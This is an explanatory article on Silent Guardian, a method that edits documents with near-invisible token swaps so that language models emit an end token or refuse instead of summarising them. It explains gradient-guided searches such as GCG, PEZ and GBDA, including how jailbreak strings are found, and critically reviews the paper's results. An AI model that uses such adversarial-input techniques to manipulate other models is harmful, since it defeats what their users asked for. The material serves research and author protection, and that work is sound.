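# Adversarial text edits that stop language models from processing a document

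## How a language model decides to stop, and why an author might want it to

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a document and an instruction, it writes a summary, a translation or an answer. Small changes to the document, sometimes a few characters, can make the model write nothing or decline the task, while leaving the text readable to people. *Silent Guardian* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed such edits to protect authors who do not want models to process their writing. The idea depends on how a model normally ends its output.

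### Tokens and the end token

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a control symbol that readers never see. The full list of a model's tokens is its vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

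Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Most systems sample, often after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding.

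Without a way to stop, this loop would run forever. The vocabulary therefore includes an end token, a control symbol that differs between model families, and the loop stops when the software picks it. The end token gets its score in the same way as any word, so it can have the highest score before the model has written anything. The table adds an end token to the toy vocabulary and shows the probabilities for three different end-token scores, with the four words' scores unchanged.

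| Token | End token scores −7 | End token scores 1.3 | End token scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| end token | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

At a score of 1.3, the end token narrowly ranks first. Greedy decoding then returns an empty output every time, but sampling does so only one time in three (about 72 times in 100 at a temperature of 0.1). The stop probability is the probability that the model gives to the end token as its first output token. Zhao and colleagues call it the protection success rate, which slightly overstates the protection, because at 0.88 someone who samples eight times should expect about one ordinary answer.

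On unedited text, a model is very unlikely to produce the end token first. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) gives the average probability of an empty output (a geometric mean) as about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. The figure is about 1 in 55,000 for Alpaca and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco, which other developers made by training LLaMA-7B further to follow instructions. To give the end token even odds, an edit would have to raise its score, relative to the other tokens' scores, by about 9 points for LLaMA-7B and about 13 for Guanaco.

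An empty output does not prove that somebody has tampered with the document, because models also return empty outputs when the text is unedited. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude models sometimes return two or three tokens with no content, typically after a tool result, when the model treats its turn as complete. The page also lists other reasons for stopping, including a length limit, a stop string chosen by the developer and a safety classifier that blocks the reply.

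An edit can also be meant to cause a refusal, in which the model declines the task in words. The model then writes ordinary tokens ("I can't help with that") before the end token. Such an edit has to make the opening of a refusal likely, whereas an edit meant to cause an empty output only has to make the end token likely at the start.

### What the author controls

The author controls only the document. Someone else chooses the model, the temperature and the instructions before or after the document, such as "Summarize the preceding text." Chat software adds its own system prompt and control symbols. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) represents the model's input as *c*<sub>S</sub> ⊕ *x* ⊕ *c*<sub>E</sub>, where ⊕ joins pieces of text, *x* is the part the attacker writes, and *c*<sub>S</sub> and *c*<sub>E</sub> are the text before and after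 it. The attacker looks for an *x* that works on average over many possible surroundings. An author who wants to protect a document has the same problem, except that *x* must still be the document.

An end token typed into the document does not stop generation, because the loop stops when the model produces that token, not when the token appears in its input.

Zhao and colleagues want to protect text from three kinds of misuse. The first concerns copyright, since people use models to plagiarise a work or imitate its style. The second is rumour, where someone gives a model a genuine text, such as a government notice, and asks for false stories based on it. The third is profiling. They cite research in which GPT-4 inferred a writer's gender, income and location from social media posts, and add that models able to fetch web pages themselves make all three misuses easier to automate. They consider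 existing protections too weak. A watermark helps only after the copying has happened, and schemes that prevent copying by encoding text in odd Unicode characters fail once someone runs optical character recognition on the page.

In this setting, the author tampers with the input, and the adversary is the person running an unmodified model. This reverses the roles in most security research, where the adversary tampers with the input.

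A practical method should, in their view, meet three requirements:

- **Stealthiness.** People should not notice the edits, and the text should keep its meaning and stay easy to read.
- **Disruptiveness.** A model given the text should produce no response.
- **Scalability.** The method should handle texts of any length.

More edits generally raise the stop probability but also do more damage to the text, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In one example, the original text asks for a "compelling product launch announcement email" about a new software solution. The edits changed "compelling" to "comp sell" and "solution" to "answer", and the stop probability on Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, was then at least 0.95. A person can still understand the edited request but would almost certainly notice that something is wrong with it.

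All this concerns protection when a model reads a text. *TextCloak*, by a different group (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), aims instead to protect texts against training. It rewrites them so that a model trained on them performs worse. This does not stop a model from summarising such a text when someone pastes it into a prompt.

### Adversarial examples, in images and in text

Documents edited in this way are a kind of adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could change an image classifier's answer by altering the image so slightly that people could hardly see a difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the definition has stayed much the same since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking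 input that comes from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and leads the model to a wrong output. Formally, the goal is to find an input *x*′ that minimises a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the desired one, subject to *ρ*(*x*, *x*′) < *ε*, where *ρ* measures the distance between the original input *x* and the altered input *x*′, and *ε* is the limit on that distance.

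Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such tiny changes work because networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting each of *n* pixel values by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 100,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a shift of 0.004 (about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store), the total moves by 4, which is a large change even though no single pixel has visibly changed.

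This trick does not carry over to text, because a token cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Even the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, so spreading the change over thousands of places would mean rewriting the document.

The other difficulty is *ρ*. For images, researchers settled on simple bounds, such as a change of at most 8/255 in any pixel, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that this let them compare methods with numbers. Attacks on language models almost never have a bound. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content, this makes some sense, because the output is harmful whatever the input looked like. But a protected document has to remain the same document for its readers, so a measure of change is essential, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

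The number of changed characters is a weak measure of how much an edit changes a text's meaning. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) note in *HotFlip* that replacing the single word "good" with "bad" in a film review reverses the review. Misspellings change the meaning less. When the same researchers changed characters in news items so that a classifier got the topic wrong, the median accuracy of human readers at the same task fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. Another measure is a semantic similarity score, which is the cosine of the angle between lists of numbers representing the two texts. It only approximates sameness of meaning, and a text can score well on it and still look odd.

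### Searching for an edit

Finding an edit that works by trying every possibility is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 120-token document allows about 3.8 million single-token replacements, and each would need its own run of the model. Replacing two tokens at once allows trillions of combinations.

Gradients reduce this work. A gradient measures how much the loss would change if each input number changed slightly, and one backward calculation through the model gives the result for every input number. To apply this to tokens, software can represent each one as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient with respect to this list has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry is an estimate of how much putting that token at that position in the text would help.

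Ebrahimi and colleagues used this method on a news classifier that read text character by character. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) applied a similar search to language models, to find out what the models had learned rather than to attack them. They searched for extra words that would draw out the right answer. They used the gradient to pick candidate tokens for a position, ran the model with each one and kept the best. For judging whether a film review was positive, the best addition they found for one model was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which worked better than a phrase they had written by hand.

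Most later work builds on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the output that the searcher wants. Each round, GCG uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist the *k* most promising replacement tokens at every position open to change. It then draws a random batch of single replacements from these shortlists, runs the model on each, and starts the next round from the text with the lowest loss. GCG needs to run the model because the gradient describes tiny changes and a token swap is a large one, so the gradient's estimates are often wrong.

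AutoPrompt fixes one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its batch from all positions. GCG's wider search worked better when Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna reproduce given strings exactly, succeeding with 88% of the strings compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. The search still takes a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues used batches of 512 candidates over 500 to 3,000 rounds, or between 256,000 and 1.5 million trial runs for a single string. Silent Guardian uses a method related to GCG to make the model produce the end token, and allows only replacements that resemble the original token.

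How much the gradient helps is open to dispute. Rando and colleagues describe searches over tokens as extremely inefficient and close to random, and say they typically produce gibberish. They also object that nobody can write "harmful output" as a formula, so researchers optimise a rough substitute. That objection does not apply to stopping a model, where the goal is one probability that anyone with the model can compute, but the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens remains.

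Gradients also require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. Anyone can have this for open-weight models, but not for commercial models that companies offer only as a service. With those, the searcher has query-only access and can only submit text and see the output. Instead of using gradients, the searcher can make random changes and keep those that help. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their white-box search with one that queried the classifier with random character changes, and the white-box search succeeded much more often. Geiping and colleagues group the methods slightly differently, with a separate category for those in which another language model guides the search.

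Query-only searches are much easier if the service returns token probabilities. The searcher can then see that an edit raised the stop probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, keep that edit and build on it. If the service returns only text, the model gives an ordinary answer to both versions of the document nearly every time, so the searcher can't tell that the edit helped.

An author can also optimise the edit on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on models it wasn't optimised for. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Zhao and colleagues plan for the case in which the author has the target model's weights and the harder case in which the author knows only roughly which models a reader might use.

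## Silent Guardian: how the search for edits works

Silent Guardian combines a loss that measures how far a text is from stopping a model with a search, called Super Tailored Protection, that lowers this loss by swapping tokens for similar ones. Zhao and colleagues worked with the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, Vicuna and Guanaco, all open-weight models. They posted the method in December 2023, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* later accepted it.

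### From response length to a loss

The derivation starts from the expected length of the response, which is the average number of tokens the model would write if someone submitted the same text many times. Each possible response *r* has a probability *p*(*r*) and a length len(*r*), which includes the end token, so an empty response has a length of 1. The expected length is the sum of *p*(*r*) × len(*r*) over all possible responses.

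Let *q* be the stop probability and *m* the average length of all the other responses. Then

expected length = *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × *m*.

Every other response has at least two tokens, so *m* is at least 2, and the expected length reaches its minimum of 1 only if *q* = 1, when the model gives the end token all the probability. Even a high stop probability can leave the expected length far above this minimum. If *q* = 0.9 and the other responses average 300 tokens, the expected length is 30.9 tokens.

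Nobody can compute the expected length exactly, because it is a sum over every response the model could give. Estimating it would mean generating many full responses for each version of the text. Computing the stop probability takes only one run of the model, so Zhao and colleagues maximise that instead.

The two goals have the same optimum but can rank other versions of a document differently. Suppose one version has a stop probability of 0.5 and otherwise gets 400-token answers, while another has a stop probability of 0.4 and otherwise gets 10-token answers. The first has the better stop probability, but its expected length is 200.5 tokens, compared with 6.4 for the second. This seems to matter little in practice, since Zhao and colleagues saw very few outputs that ended quickly without stopping at the first token.

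The loss is −log *q*, using the natural logarithm. A stop probability of 1 in 55,000, the average for Alpaca on unedited text, gives a loss of 10.9. A stop probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.95 gives 0.05. The logarithm affects which edits the search picks only when the search adds up losses over several prompts. For a single prompt, the gradient of −log *q* is the gradient of *q* multiplied by −1/*q*, so both rank the candidates in the same way.

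GCG uses the same kind of loss with a longer target, such as the opening words of a compliant answer. Zou and colleagues avoided one-token targets because the search might then find a string that makes the model drop the user's request, as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" would. Silent Guardian aims to make the model drop the request, and its one-token target is the complete response. Zhao and colleagues also suggest "I am sorry, but" as a target for authors who prefer a refusal. They expect this target to be harder to reach when the model can answer the prompt.

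### One round of the search

Each round changes at most one token. With the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, it goes as follows:

1. The software writes every token of the text as a one-hot vector, runs the model and computes the gradient of the loss at each position.
2. For each position, it finds the 10 tokens whose embeddings are closest to that of the current token. An embedding is the list of numbers by which the model represents a token.
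3. From these 10, it shortlists the 5 that the gradient predicts will give the lowest loss.
4. It makes 1,024 copies of the text and divides them equally among the positions. In each copy, it replaces the token at that copy's position with a random token from the shortlist.
5. It runs the model on all the copies and keeps the one with the lowest loss as the starting text for the next round.

The search ends after 15 rounds. The loss was still falling for most texts at that point, so more rounds would have raised the stop probability further.

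The first step uses one-hot vectors because a model normally looks up each embedding in a table with one row per token, and a lookup has no gradient. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table picks out the same row, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains, and is differentiable.

The second step measures how close two tokens are by the cosine between their embeddings. A token's nearest neighbours are often variants of it, such as "Tourists" for "tourists", or symbols that look the same but have a different code. The embedding table is part of the model, so the search doesn't need a second model to measure similarity.

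Every token gets ten neighbours, even if the tenth is a poor match. Earlier researchers set a minimum similarity instead. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped whole words in film reviews, they required a cosine above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and left very common words alone. Under these rules, they could fool the classifier with one or two swaps on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, looked for single-word swaps that keep a model from learning anything useful when it trains on a text. They also began with a minimum similarity, but dropped it for longer texts because finding words that met it took too long. Taking a fixed number of neighbours avoids this problem but allows less similar replacements.

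The resemblance to the original token can also weaken from round to round. The search looks for neighbours of the current token, not of the original, and Zhao and colleagues report that many rounds changed the same few positions repeatedly. Successive replacements can therefore move further from the original, and the algorithm does not limit this drift.

The batch in step 4 is larger than it needs to be for short texts. A 40-token text gets about 26 copies per position, and a 120-token text gets 8 or 9. With five candidates per position, these texts have only 200 and 600 possible replacements. Testing each one once would take fewer runs than the random batch and wouldn't miss any. With 8 copies per position, the random draw has about a 17% chance of missing any given candidate (0.8<sup>8</sup>). Sampling saves work only above 204 tokens, where the possible replacements outnumber the copies.

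Step 5 compares the copies with each other, not with the current text, so a round could raise the loss. But step 2, read literally, counts each token among its own ten neighbours, since no token is closer to it than itself. Some copies may therefore be unchanged, and if any are, the loss can't rise.

The search works on tokens, but the author publishes characters, which the reader's software may split into different tokens. For example, if the search leaves "note" and "book" next to each other as two tokens, the software may merge them into the single token "notebook", and the model gets an input that the search never tested. The published algorithm doesn't check for this.

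### The sign of the gradient

The shortlist in step 3 depends on getting a sign right. Suppose the current token at some position is *a* and the search is considering *b*. Swapping them removes the 1 in *a*'s place in the one-hot vector and puts a 1 in *b*'s place. If *G*(*b*) is the gradient's entry for *b* at that position, the first-order approximation is

change in loss ≈ *G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*).

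Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same formula but looked for the largest value, because they wanted to raise the classifier's loss. To lower the loss, an author needs the smallest value. Since *G*(*a*) is the same for every candidate at that position, the best candidates are those with the lowest *G*(*b*).

Zhao and colleagues define a score *h* = −*G*, so the best candidates have the highest *h*. They write that a smaller *h* makes the loss fall faster, but then sort the candidates by *h* in descending order and take the top five. The sorting is correct and matches GCG, which also takes the highest values of the negative gradient. Following their explanation would shortlist the other five of the ten neighbours.

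### A round worked by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. The text contains the word "solution", the current loss is 3.00 (a stop probability of 0.05), and the gradient's entry for "solution" is 0.40. To keep the example small, the search covers one position with three neighbours and shortlists two of them.

| Candidate | *G* | *h* = −*G* | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss | True stop probability |
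|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | −1.10 | 1.10 | −1.50 | 1.50 | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| Solution | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.90 | 2.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| solutions | 0.90 | −0.90 | +0.50 | 3.50 | 3.40 | 0.03 |

The predicted change for "answer" is −1.10 − 0.40 = −1.50, so it looks like the best choice. "Solution" comes second, and the search drops "solutions" without computing its true loss. It then runs the model on the other two. In fact, "answer" raises the loss to 3.20, while "Solution" lowers it to 2.30, so the search keeps "Solution". The next round starts from the text containing "Solution" and computes a new gradient.

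The prediction for "answer" fails because the approximation assumes the loss changes linearly. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two embeddings. Restricting the search to near neighbours should therefore make the gradient more reliable and keep the text similar.

The trial runs catch such errors, as they do in GCG. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) relies on this to replace GCG's computed gradient with a predicted one that doesn't have to be exact. Li and colleagues instead took the highest-ranked swap that met their conditions without first checking its true loss. In the example, they would have chosen "answer" and made the text slightly worse.

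Keeping "Solution" doubles the stop probability, which lowers the loss by 0.7. If 15 rounds in a row each lowered the loss by that much, it would fall by 10.5, and Alpaca's stop probability would rise from 1 in 55,000 to about two in three.

### How it differs from GCG

Zhao and colleagues describe their search as an improvement on GCG, which adds a short string of any tokens after the user's request. The main change is that Silent Guardian edits the document itself and may only replace tokens with similar ones.

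The table compares the settings Zhao and colleagues used for texts of 40 to 120 tokens with those Zou and colleagues used to test GCG.

| | Super Tailored Protection | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens open to change | the whole text (40 to 120) | 20 added tokens |
| Candidates per position | 5, from the 10 most similar | 256, from the whole vocabulary |
| Possible replacements per round | 200 to 600 | 5,120 |
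| Copies tested per round | 1,024 | 512 |
| Rounds | 15 | 500 |
| Total trial runs | 15,360 | 256,000 |

GCG tests about a tenth of its possible replacements in each round and makes up for this by running many more rounds. Super Tailored Protection can test most of its options, but they are much weaker because each must stay close to the current token. It is also limited to a few rounds, because fifteen replacements could alter more than a third of a 40-token text, or an eighth of a 120-token one.

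Some online services screen their inputs for attacks, and Zhao and colleagues argue that replacements scattered through the text are also harder to detect than a string of gibberish before or after a prompt.

### The two baselines, PEZ and GBDA

Zhao and colleagues compared their search with two older methods, PEZ and GBDA. Both avoid the problem of discrete tokens by adjusting continuous numbers and turning them back into tokens.

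*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, mainly to find prompts for image generators. PEZ keeps an adjustable vector for each position. In each step, it finds the real token nearest to each vector, computes the gradient for the text made of those tokens, and uses that gradient to move the adjustable vectors. At the end, it outputs the nearest tokens.

A one-dimensional example shows why PEZ keeps the adjustable vectors. Suppose two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves the vector from 0 towards 1 by 0.1. A method that snaps to the nearest token after every step keeps returning to 0. In PEZ the steps add up, so after six of them the vector is at 0.6 and the nearest token is at 1. But the gradient at 0 may be a poor guide to the loss at 1, and PEZ switches tokens without first comparing their losses.

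*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, which optimises a table of probabilities rather than a single text. The table has a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The model's input at each position is a blend of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities in that row. Random noise and a temperature setting (a technique called Gumbel-softmax) push each blend towards a single token while still allowing a gradient to be computed. After the optimisation, GBDA draws texts from the table until one works. This may take several tries, because a drawn text can fail even when the blends succeed.

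The full version of GBDA adds two terms to the loss. One penalises text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other penalises text whose meaning differs from the original's. This version worked well against classifiers. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the accuracy of one news classifier from 95.1% to 2.5%.

Making a chat model produce a given output seems to be much harder for PEZ and GBDA. Zou and colleagues tested both methods, along with GCG, on making Vicuna and Llama 2 reproduce 100 given strings exactly. PEZ and GBDA failed on every string with both models, while GCG succeeded on most of the strings with each model.

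For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran PEZ and GBDA with the loss −log *q*, starting from the document to be protected. They left out GBDA's two extra terms, which need another model, so the comparison is unfair to GBDA on how much it damages the text. The omission should, if anything, have helped GBDA raise the stop probability, since that was its only remaining objective, but neither method raised it much. GBDA's random noise also moved it away from the original text in the first round, which made the loss jump.

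These baselines are now old. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods on jailbreaks, using the same amount of computation for each, and found that some little-used methods beat the defaults. An author today could probably find a better search method than one derived from the original GCG, although the ranking may be different when the goal is to stop a model.

### Allowing for several requests at once

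The basic search optimises the document on its own, without the requests that readers add to it. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a variant for authors who can guess what readers will ask. The author lists likely requests, and the search computes the loss with each one attached to the document. It then minimises the weighted sum

*η*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *η*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + … + *η*<sub>*n*</sub>*L*<sub>*n*</sub>,

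where *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss with request *i* and *η*<sub>*i*</sub> is its weight. Only the document's tokens can change. In the accepted version of the paper, the requests are five ways of asking for a rewrite, including "Could you rephrase the following text?", and the search averages the loss over them. A sum over several models that share a vocabulary works in the same way.

The average of −log *q* over several requests depends on the geometric mean of the stop probabilities, which a single very low value can greatly reduce. Suppose one document stops the model with a probability of 0.9 for four requests but only 0.0001 for the fifth. Its average loss is 1.93. Another document with a stop probability of 0.5 for all five requests has an average loss of 0.69, so the search would favor it, even though its average stop probability is lower (0.5 compared with 0.72). This suits an author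 who doesn't know which request will come, because a reader who gets no output can try another wording.

The printed algorithm for this variant uses the weighted sum to compute the gradient but chooses the best copy by its loss on the document alone. If the software does the same, the requests affect only the shortlists. Zou and colleagues use the sum for both steps in GCG's version for several prompts, which is probably what was intended here too. They also start with one prompt and add the next only when the string works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them.

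If the search uses the sum in both places, each request adds a full set of trial runs. With five requests, 15 rounds would take 76,800 runs instead of 15,360.

### Computing cost

Protecting one text took about 12 minutes on a single graphics processor, an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 8000. In tests on passages from a novel, with Vicuna and 15 rounds, Zhao and colleagues report average times of 12.95 minutes for 40 tokens, 13.15 minutes for 80 and 15.18 minutes for 120, so tripling the length added only 17% to the time.

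For longer texts, the time should grow roughly linearly with length, because every trial run processes the whole document. A straight line fitted to the three averages gives about 11.5 minutes plus 1.7 seconds per token, or around 40 minutes for a document of 1,000 tokens. Three points are weak evidence for extrapolating that far. Also, 15 replacements would change at most 1.5% of a document that long.

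Smaller batches can make the search much faster. Zhao and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings on one text, with batches of 16 to 512 copies, 8 to 12 neighbours and shortlists of 4 to 6. They stopped each search once the stop probability reached 0.9. The fastest combination took about 6 seconds, but others had not reached 0.9 after 100 rounds, and an author couldn't know in advance which settings would be fastest. Still, some of the saving probably carries over to other short texts, where most of the 1,024 copies duplicate one another.

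## Silent Guardian: how often the edited text stopped the models

Zhao and colleagues tested their search only on LLaMA, Vicuna (version 1.3) and Guanaco, which are all 2023 models from a single family. They left out the GPT models because the search needs a model's weights.

Zhao and colleagues used two sets of texts. The first consists of 80 prompts for testing chatbots. GPT-4 generated them, ten in each of eight categories, according to *Vicuna*, LMSYS's announcement of the Vicuna model. Zhao and colleagues list nine categories because they separate coding from math, which the original set combines. Many of the prompts are short instructions, such as "Write a captivating movie review for a recently released science fiction film". Few authors would want to protect a text like this, and a user would have no reason to add a request because the text already contains one.

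The second set is closer to the intended use. It has 30 passages from a novel, *Warden*, with ten each of about 40, 80 and 120 tokens. The longest are only about a paragraph. Zhao and colleagues also ran the search on passages of up to 320 tokens, but they did so to measure computing time.

### Results by category and length

The table shows the average stop probability for the chatbot prompts after 15 rounds of the search. Fermi questions ask for a rough estimate of some quantity.

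| Category | Vicuna | LLaMA | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Roleplay | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Common sense | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Fermi | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Math | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Generic | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the nine categories | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

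With the same settings, the search did about twice as well on Vicuna as on the other two models. The differences between categories are less reliable. Guanaco's highest and lowest figures are for math and coding, which together have only ten prompts, so a few unusual prompts could account for the gap. Zhao and colleagues note that the edits disrupted the counterfactual and math prompts more because those prompts are short. But length doesn't explain the stop probabilities, since Vicuna's figure is lowest for counterfactual prompts and nearly perfect for math.

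On the novel passages, Vicuna's stop probability stayed about the same as the text got longer, at 0.83 for 40 tokens and 0.81 for both 80 and 120. LLaMA's rose from 0.49 to 0.56 and then 0.69, and Guanaco's from 0.57 to 0.66 and 0.67. Fifteen rounds of edits therefore worked about as well on 120-token passages as on 40-token ones, or better, even though they changed a smaller share of the text. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the larger number of places the search can choose from in a longer text. Each average covers only ten passages, and it would be risky to extend the trend to documents of several thousand tokens.

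The two baselines hardly worked. PEZ reached at most 0.10 in any category on any model, and GBDA at most 0.02. Both are weak baselines, since they had also failed in Zou and colleagues' tests on chat models. Zhao and colleagues did not include GCG, which had done well in those tests. Running GCG on the same texts, free to choose any token, would have shown how much the requirement for similar replacements lowers the stop probability.

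The results tables also omit results for the unedited texts. This matters for Vicuna because the end token already ranked near the top before any edit, so PEZ's 0.05 may be no better than leaving the text alone.

### What a stop probability of 0.8 means

Zhao and colleagues report the probability of sampling the end token and did not count how many conversations ended. They define this probability "at T=0", a temperature of zero. But at that temperature the model always picks the top-ranked token, so the probability could only be 0 or 1. Their formula is the ordinary softmax, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.

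If a text has a stop probability of 0.8, greedy decoding always gives an empty output, because no other token can have a probability above 0.2. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives an empty output 80% of the time. The probability that five independent attempts all come back empty is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33, so a user who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one output that isn't empty. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the stop probability to at least 0.94, and the chance that all five attempts come back empty rises to at least about 74%.

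An average of 0.8 over several texts is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how the texts differ. The table compares two invented sets of ten texts, each with an average of 0.8.

| Share of texts with only empty outputs | All ten texts at 0.8 | Eight texts at 1, two at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 80% |
| One sample | 80% | 80% |
| Five samples | 33% | 80% |

For any set with this average, the expected share after five samples lies between 33% and 80%. The lower averages allow an even wider range. With LLaMA's average of 0.42, greedy decoding could stop on none of the prompts, if every prompt has a stop probability of 0.42 and some other token always has 0.5, or on 42% of them, if those prompts always stop the model and the rest never do.

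Even without edits, an empty output is common when software searches for the single most probable complete response instead of choosing one token at a time. *MAP's not dead yet* ran this search on 1,000 unedited instructions and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them on LLaMA, 16% on Alpaca and 7.7% on Guanaco. This happens because any particular long answer has a tiny probability. A 50-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 1 in 70,000, which is lower than LLaMA's average of 1 in 9,000 for an empty output. Authors can't rely on this effect because most systems sample their responses, which would produce an empty output only once in thousands of attempts.

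### Instructions before and after the text

Someone who wants to exploit a passage from a novel will normally add an instruction to it, so Zhao and colleagues tested three instructions placed before the text and three after it. The simplest were "Summarize following text" and "Summarize the preceding text", and the longest also asked for a rewrite. The search had optimised the passages without any of these instructions. The last two columns of the table are averages over the three instructions.

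| Model | Tokens in passage | Passage alone | Instruction before | Instruction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 40 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna | 80 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Vicuna | 120 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA | 40 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LLaMA | 80 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA | 120 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Guanaco | 40 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Guanaco | 80 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
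| Guanaco | 120 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

With an instruction in front of the text, Vicuna's stop probability averages roughly 0.43 and ranges from 0.25 to 0.56 across individual instructions. Zhao and colleagues describe the remaining protection as relatively high, which seems generous. At a probability of 0.43, five samples would all come back empty only about 1.5% of the time. Greedy decoding may not stop either, since another token could have a higher probability.

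Silent Guardian also concludes that added instructions do less harm to longer texts. This held for LLaMA and Guanaco when the instructions came before the text. LLaMA kept about a quarter of its stop probability at 40 tokens and nearly half at 120. But Vicuna kept about half at every length, and when the instruction came after the text, LLaMA lost more at 120 tokens than at 40.

They also conclude that longer instructions weaken the protection less than short ones. The longest of the three instructions left the most protection when it came after the text (0.51 to 0.56 on Vicuna, compared with 0.25 to 0.39 for the other two). When it came before the text, it left slightly less protection on Vicuna than the shorter ones did. The instructions also differ in wording, so it is hard to say that length was the cause.

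An author who can guess the instruction can do much better. Zhao and colleagues ran the variant of the search that averages the loss over five rewriting requests, using 40-token passages and Vicuna. The stop probability was between 0.88 and 0.91 with these requests in front of the text, and averaged 0.81 with 100 other rewriting requests written by ChatGPT.

This is the most encouraging result for practical use, but the test was narrower than it sounds. The list of 100 requests has only 53 distinct entries. One of these, "Would you mind rewording the following text?", is also one of the five that the search had optimised for. The rest are close paraphrases, such as "Could you put the following text into other words?" All of them come before the text, and none asks for a summary or a translation. The result shows that the edits survive a change of wording, but whether they survive a change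 of task is untested. Zhao and colleagues also did not try the basic search with these rewriting requests, so part of the improvement over the earlier 0.46 could be because rewriting requests interfere less than summary requests.

### The missing chat template

Chat software wraps the user's message in a template made up of a system prompt and control symbols. Vicuna's template begins with a sentence describing a chat between a curious user and a helpful assistant. A label then marks the user's message, and another label after the message marks where the assistant's reply should begin. From version 1.1 onwards, the end token follows each of the assistant's replies.

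Zhao and colleagues don't mention a template, and their results suggest that they gave the models the bare text. For unedited prompts, Vicuna's top-ranked first token was consistently a line break, and the end token usually came second or third. If the prompts had ended with a label that calls for a reply, the top-ranked token would probably have been the first word of an answer. After bare text that ends in a full stop, a new line or the end of the text is a natural continuation, because nothing marks the text as a message that needs a reply. Vicuna may even treat a complete passage as a finished reply, which the end token always followed in its training.

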